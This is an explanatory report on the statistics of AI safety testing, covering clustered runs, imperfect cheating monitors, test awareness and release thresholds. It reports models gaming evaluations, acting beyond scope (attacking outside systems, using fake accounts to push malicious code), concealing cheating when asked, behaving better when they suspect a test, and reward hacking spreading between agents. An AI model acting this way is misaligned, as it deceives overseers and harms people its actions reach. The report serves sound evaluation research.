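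With that correlation, Gray Swan's 1,000 assumed runs would provide only as much information as 46 independent runs. This estimate is probably too low, because Arena repeated exactly the same request, while Gray Swan also varied its scenarios.

Pairing Astra and Fable by scenario, as on a static benchmark, would reduce the standard error of the gap between them. If their scenario rates had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be about 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.6.

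However, the normal approximation behind all these figures is poor when failures are rare. Under the assumed design, 4.1% means that Fable cheated in 41 runs. It might have cheated once or twice in most scenarios, or 40 times in one scenario and once in another. In the second case, nearly the whole gap would depend on Gray Swan's choice to include one particular scenario. If 1 in 25 possible scenarios made Fable cheat this often, a new set of 25 would contain none of them 36% of the time.

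An exact sign test counts the scenarios in which each model cheated more, so it does not need the normal approximation. If one model is worse in every scenario where the two differ, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if there are at least six such scenarios. With five, a result this one-sided would arise by chance 6% of the time.

Clustering also weakens the rule of three. Suppose a model never cheated in 1,000 runs spread over 25 scenarios. The rule's upper limit of 0.3% holds only if the runs are independent, and with no failures there is no way to tell how they cluster. A cautious analyst would count only the scenarios, which rules out only that the model would cheat in more than about 11% of scenarios like these. Testing a limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires many different scenarios, and running a few of them more often is a poor substitute.

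### Failures that the test misses

An upper bound on the failure rate covers only the failures that the judge recognizes. If a judge detects 80% of failures and raises no false alarms, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000/0.8, or 3,750, clean runs. If nobody knows what share the judge detects, the number of clean runs doesn't establish a bound on the true failure rate.

For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is cautious about its own figures on cheating. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers security exercises in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the task's rules. A language model reads the full record of each run and flags attempts to cheat. AISI revised this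 monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had already identified.

Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs. The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers that were not part of the exercise and probing the testing software for the answer. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concludes that training methods matter more than capability.

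A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a limit but can't show that it stays within one. Ranking models by their lower bounds can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose the monitor flags 6% of model A's runs and 5% of model B's, but detects 90% of A's cheating and only half of B's. The true rates are then 6.7% and 10%, so B cheats more, and more runs would not correct the ranking.

AISI found that asking the models about cheating was not a reliable alternative. They did not consistently admit to their attempts when asked, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Many had also left no written reasoning about the cheating.

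NIST, the US standards agency, had human reviewers confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported from older test records. This protects against false alarms, but NIST warns that its review tool may have missed cases, and that the figures cover only what the tool detected and don't measure any model's behavior in absolute terms. The models and the number of attempts also vary between benchmarks, so the records are a poor basis for ranking models.

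Planting loopholes in a benchmark can reduce errors in detecting cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes whose use a program can detect to a benchmark of coding and command-line tasks. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but total cheating may be higher because an agent may find a shortcut that the designers did not plan.

The definition of failure matters as much as the ability to detect it. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's December test, models took an action before refusing. Counting these cases as failures would raise the average failure rate well above the reported 15%. The stricter definition is the right one if a single action can send money or delete a file.

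### Models that suspect a test

A clean record is also weak evidence if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects one in a share a of test runs and never fails in those runs. If it fails at a rate f the rest of the time, the test will show a rate of

(1 − a) × f.

| Model | Suspects a test | Failure rate when it doesn't | Rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% of runs | 10% | 1.0% |
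| B | 20% of runs | 4% | 3.2% |

Model A looks three times as safe as Model B in the test. If neither model classifies ordinary use as a test, A will fail two and a half times as often as B in ordinary use. In that case, a larger test would only increase statistical confidence in the wrong ranking.

The same problem affects the rule of three. If a model suspects a test in 90% of 3,000 clean runs, only 300 runs are informative, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. To make this correction, the tester has to know how often the model suspects a test. An analyst could set aside runs in which the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, but a model may also suspect a test without writing it down. In one investigation, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts without such remarks, and acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

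Disagreement over Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard this is to resolve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the scope of an AISI exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these actions included using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Possible reasons include improved training and greater awareness of being tested.

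The two explanations imply very different risks once the models are in use, but they predict the same test results, so the ranking of older and newer models cannot show which is correct. The rate for Mythos 5 is itself imprecise, at 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35%). It also applies to an unusual setting, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the security safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models were off.

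A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its results look worse. In the break-ins Anthropic found in its own transcripts, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack them more freely than it would a real company, so a test that looks artificial can overstate some failure rates and understate others.

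Arena cites this problem as a reason to study agents in real use. IT之家 quotes its argument that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Ordinary sessions avoid much of the difficulty because the user wants the task done. But Arena can't ethically collect 735 cases by waiting for real criminals to use its agents, so its December test returned to a sandbox, with real requests but no real accounts or people.

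### From the test to actual use

A bound applies only to the setting that produced it. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models on 159 scenarios based on American court cases. In each scenario, the model could hide or misstate an important fact but was not told to.

| The model's task | Share of responses involving fraud |
|---|---|
| Advise a user | 3.0% |
| Draft a message for the user to send | 14.7% |
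| Act on the user's behalf | 21.4% |

A developer that tested only advice would underestimate the failure rate for agents by a factor of seven. Telling models to obey the law reduced fraud, while telling them to maximize profits increased it. A threshold therefore has to state what the model is allowed to do and under what instructions, because the model's failure rate depends on both.

Whoever sets a release threshold has to state whether it applies to one attempt or to a person who keeps trying. In Arena's December test, the average compliance rate was about 15% for a single run, but models complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests. The higher figure is more relevant to scams, since a scammer can ask again. The gap was larger in Gray Swan's public attack contests, where about 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke through a model's safeguards, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants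 (26%) succeeded at least once.

An average can also hide a dangerous category. Arena's 15 models complied in 18.9% of scam runs and 11.6% of cyberattack runs. If the limit for scams were 17%, an overall average of 15% would look safe even though the scam rate exceeded the limit.

Failures may also spread between agents that work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbors' work. Among agents with a neighbor that had cheated, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If all 256 agents cheated independently at the lower rate, about five would cheat on average. With this much imitation, one early case could lead to dozens, so the cheating rate of agents tested alone is not an upper bound on the rate in a team.

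### How developers decide on release

Developers' safety frameworks mostly use absolute criteria. For example, a framework may name a dangerous capability and require certain safeguards before the company releases a model that has it. Alignment tests can also have a minimum standard, and the developer should hold back a model that falls short of it, even if that model ranks above every competitor.

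A sensible limit on the failure rate depends on how much people will use the model and how much harm each failure could cause. Suppose a developer expects two million agent sessions a month and will accept no more than ten serious failures in that time. The limit is then five serious failures per million sessions, and showing by testing alone that a model meets it would take 600,000 runs without a serious failure.

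Separate safeguards can make the requirement more realistic. If a filter stops 99% of the model's failures, the model can fail up to once in 2,000 runs, a rate that takes 6,000 clean runs to establish. But the 99% has to hold for this model's failures. If the filter misses the same unusual cases that the model fails on, it might stop only 80%, and up to 200 failures a month would get through instead of ten.

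The most serious risks do not yet have an agreed failure rate to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether models do well on them simply because they were trained to. Cotra also points out that companies seldom make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove wrong.

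Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators check specific claims of this kind. In September 2026, leading developers promised such evaluators access similar to an employee's. A testable claim might be that an agent working unattended on a company's code disables a software test without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. An evaluator could then ask how many different tasks support the claim, how many violations the monitor misses and whether the agent recognized that it was being evaluated. Access to training records would help with the last question, because the records might show whether the developer had trained the model on similar evaluations.

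Safety rankings can still help with release decisions, especially decisions to block a release. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs. If each of the 25 scenarios counted as only one observation, the 95% interval would still run from roughly 31% to 71%. No plausible correction for clustering would bring the model's rate below a 5% limit on similar tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, but 25 scenarios are too few to show that it would meet a strict limit in other scenarios.

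Comparisons with earlier models are useful too. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. With 114 effective runs per model, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so Opus 5.5 is probably less prone to this kind of cheating. If a new model did much worse than its predecessor, its developer would have good reason to delay the release and investigate, even if the new model still ranked above most competitors.

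A ranking can also show what is achievable. If several models cheat in fewer than 5% of runs, the developer of one that cheats in half of them can't reasonably argue that current methods allow nothing better. But a 10% failure rate would not be safe just because every other model failed as often.

Indices that combine several measures are less suitable for setting a threshold. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This combination is useful in a ranking because a model can't come first by refusing everything. But in a simple average, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 81% of harmless ones gets the same 90 points as a model that does both 90% of the time, although the second model helps with ten times as many harmful requests. A company setting a release threshold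 should therefore put a separate limit on harmful compliance and use the combined score only to compare models that meet it.
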